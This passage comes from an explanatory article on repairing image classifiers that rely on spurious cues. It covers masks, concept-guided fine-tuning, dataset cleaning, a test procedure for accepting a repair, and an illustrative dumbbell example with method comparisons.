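Another classifier was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using only patients who had both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, or neither. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalising the direction that represents the tube removed most of this difference. A language model was also used to choose suspicious features from a sparse autoencoder. Penalising several directions based on these features worked as well as or better than balanced training in several cases.

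The X-ray result is less certain than the Waterbirds one. Each test group has 25 patients, so the classification of one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The team also estimated the directions from 600 X-rays that it had balanced by disease and tube. The method therefore still needed X-rays that didn't follow the usual link between disease and tube, even though the language model had no information about which ones they were.

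### Guiding training with masks

Object masks, where available, can be used to change either the training images or the heatmaps. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* compared the two methods on pictures of clothes with added cues. Training on copies that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the cue no longer matched the class. Penalising heatmaps that extended outside the garment raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though it moved up to 14 points more of the heatmap onto the garment, so a better-looking heatmap is weak evidence that the classifier has been fixed. Masking the images worked better for coloured patches and backgrounds than for a colour cast over the whole picture, which also covers the garment.

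*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reported larger gains from guiding heatmaps with more detailed masks. A language model listed useful concepts for each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation model outlined them. The method then fine-tuned vision transformers to increase the relevance shown in the heatmaps inside the outlines and reduce it elsewhere, while keeping the original predictions. Fine-tuning used only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

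Elisha and colleagues tested the result on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Averaged over four networks, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for the 500 classes and by 8.0 points for the other, unseen classes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by about 0.4 points. The gain for unseen classes suggests that the networks learned something general about which parts of an image to use. But the researchers didn't test cues without their objects, so it isn't clear which cues the networks stopped using.

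Another option is to clean the images before training. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) added a mark to every handwritten 6 in a training set. They learned a dictionary of small strokes from the images themselves, used a mask to find the strokes that overlapped the mark, and subtracted these from the training images. For three kinds of mark, the retrained networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on clean images.

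Future networks trained on the cleaned images won't learn the mark either, which is an advantage over editing a network. But the test used small, simple images, and subtracting strokes is unlikely to remove an arm cleanly from a photograph.

### A procedure for accepting a repair

Whatever the method, one can use the same tests to decide whether to keep the result:

1. Before making the repair, set the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group. Put aside final test photographs that nobody will use for estimating directions, training or choosing settings. Photographs of the same scene should all be in the same set.
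2. Test the object alone and the cue alone, to check separately for misses and false alarms.
3. Report accuracy for all combinations of class and cue, and how much the logits change when only the cue changes.
4. Test other classes one by one, especially those that look like the object or for which the cue is real evidence.
5. Make a random edit of equal size and run the same tests. For a concept direction, this means removing a random direction, scaled so that the activations change by the same amount on average. For retraining, it means using the same number of photographs and steps but keeping the original correlation.
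6. Check other likely cues, because the classifier may now rely on them more.

The random edit is important because disturbing a network can help by accident, as some random edits to CLIP's attention heads did.

The number of test photographs also affects how precisely accuracy can be measured. If the true accuracy is 80%, a test with 200 photographs will usually give a figure within about 5.5 points of it. Counting the errors a repair corrects and the new ones it creates also helps. If a repair corrects errors on 20 photographs and creates errors on five, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time if corrections and new errors were equally likely.

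Here are illustrative results for two repairs of the dumbbell classifier, with 200 final photographs in each row. For photographs of the arm alone, any answer except "dumbbell" counts as correct.

| Photographs | Minimum | Before | Random feature off | Arm feature off | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell in a hand | 95% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Dumbbell on the floor | 80% | 40% | 40% | 41% | 82% |
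| Arm alone | 90% | 60% | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| Neither | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Barbell | 73% | 75% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Band Aid on an arm | 78% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 79% |

Switching off the arm feature corrects most false alarms, and the random edit shows that this isn't due to chance. But switching off the feature hardly helps with dumbbells on the floor and causes errors on held ones. Retraining the last layer meets the minimum for all four dumbbell groups but fails on barbells, presumably because the classifier now relies too much on the plates.

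Neither the edited classifier nor the retrained one passes the final test. The obvious next step is to add photographs of barbells to the retraining set. Because these test results prompted that change, the new classifier needs a new set of photographs for its final test.

### When the cue is legitimate context

Removing a cue can be a mistake if the cue is reliable wherever people will use the classifier. Elisha and colleagues note that a branch can help identify a lorikeet and water can help identify a duck, although water is the spurious cue in Waterbirds. One network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 81.5% to 80.3% when they used masks of the whole object, but rose to 82.6% with their concept masks. The whole-object masks may have done worse partly because they exclude useful context, though the concept masks also pick out the most informative parts of the object.

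A similar trade-off often occurs when the cue really is spurious. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, several methods improved accuracy when the cue no longer matched the class but lowered it when the cue still did.

Whether a repair improves overall accuracy depends on how common the exceptions are. In the illustrative table, retraining gains 42 points on dumbbells on the floor and loses three on those in a hand. If all dumbbells are either held or on the floor, it gives more correct answers once more than 3/45, or about 7%, are on the floor. Switching off the arm feature gains one point and loses eight, so for dumbbells alone it pays only if more than 89% are on the floor. (Fewer false alarms might still justify it.)

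The classifier's purpose also matters. Growing follicles are larger on average, so size is a useful clue to their stage. But the follicle images come from a project to test whether chemicals harm the ovaries. If a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage, a classifier that relied on size could miscount them.

A compromise is to let context help when the object is hard to see, but not trigger the class by itself. An arm could then support "dumbbell" when the plates are blurred, but the classifier would still have to pass the false-alarm test on images with an arm and no dumbbell. Last-layer methods suit this because they can reduce the arm feature's weight for "dumbbell" without changing its weight for other classes.

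More specific rules may also be possible. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue, or by the ears when the tongue wasn't visible. A similar rule could make the network ignore arms unless it detects plates, but nobody has tested this on dumbbells.

### Choosing a method for the dumbbell

| Situation | First method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
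| Only false alarms, and few labelled photographs | SpuFix, or switching off an arm feature | Errors on dumbbells in a hand |
| Matched pairs with and without the arm | Removing the arm's direction when a detector finds an arm | Losing evidence from the dumbbell |
| Matched pairs, and fine-tuning is possible | RR-ClArC or reliance shaping | The network represents the arm in another direction |
| At least 100 photographs in each of the four groups | DFR | New confusion with barbells |
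| Cue labels for the whole training set, with enough exceptions | Group DRO | Memorising the rarest group |
| Hardly any exceptions, but a good image generator | CFKD with a person as the teacher | Unrealistic pictures |
| A new last layer still misses dumbbells on the floor | Fine-tuning earlier layers on new photographs | Losing accuracy on other classes |

The figure of 100 photographs is a rough guess based on DFR's success with 93 per group on Follicles and 133 on Waterbirds. If the classifier makes both errors, DFR is a sensible place to start because it can address both and takes little compute.

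CFKD is less attractive for dumbbells than one would expect from its scores. Its published tests involve two classes, and its explainer normally handles one pair of classes at a time, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. CFKD could be limited to "dumbbell" and a few similar classes, but the generator would also have to draw the hidden part of the handle. That may be difficult if its training images include few dumbbells that no one is holding. Dumbbells are easy to find and move, so photographing a few hundred on floors, racks and benches would probably take less work than using CFKD.
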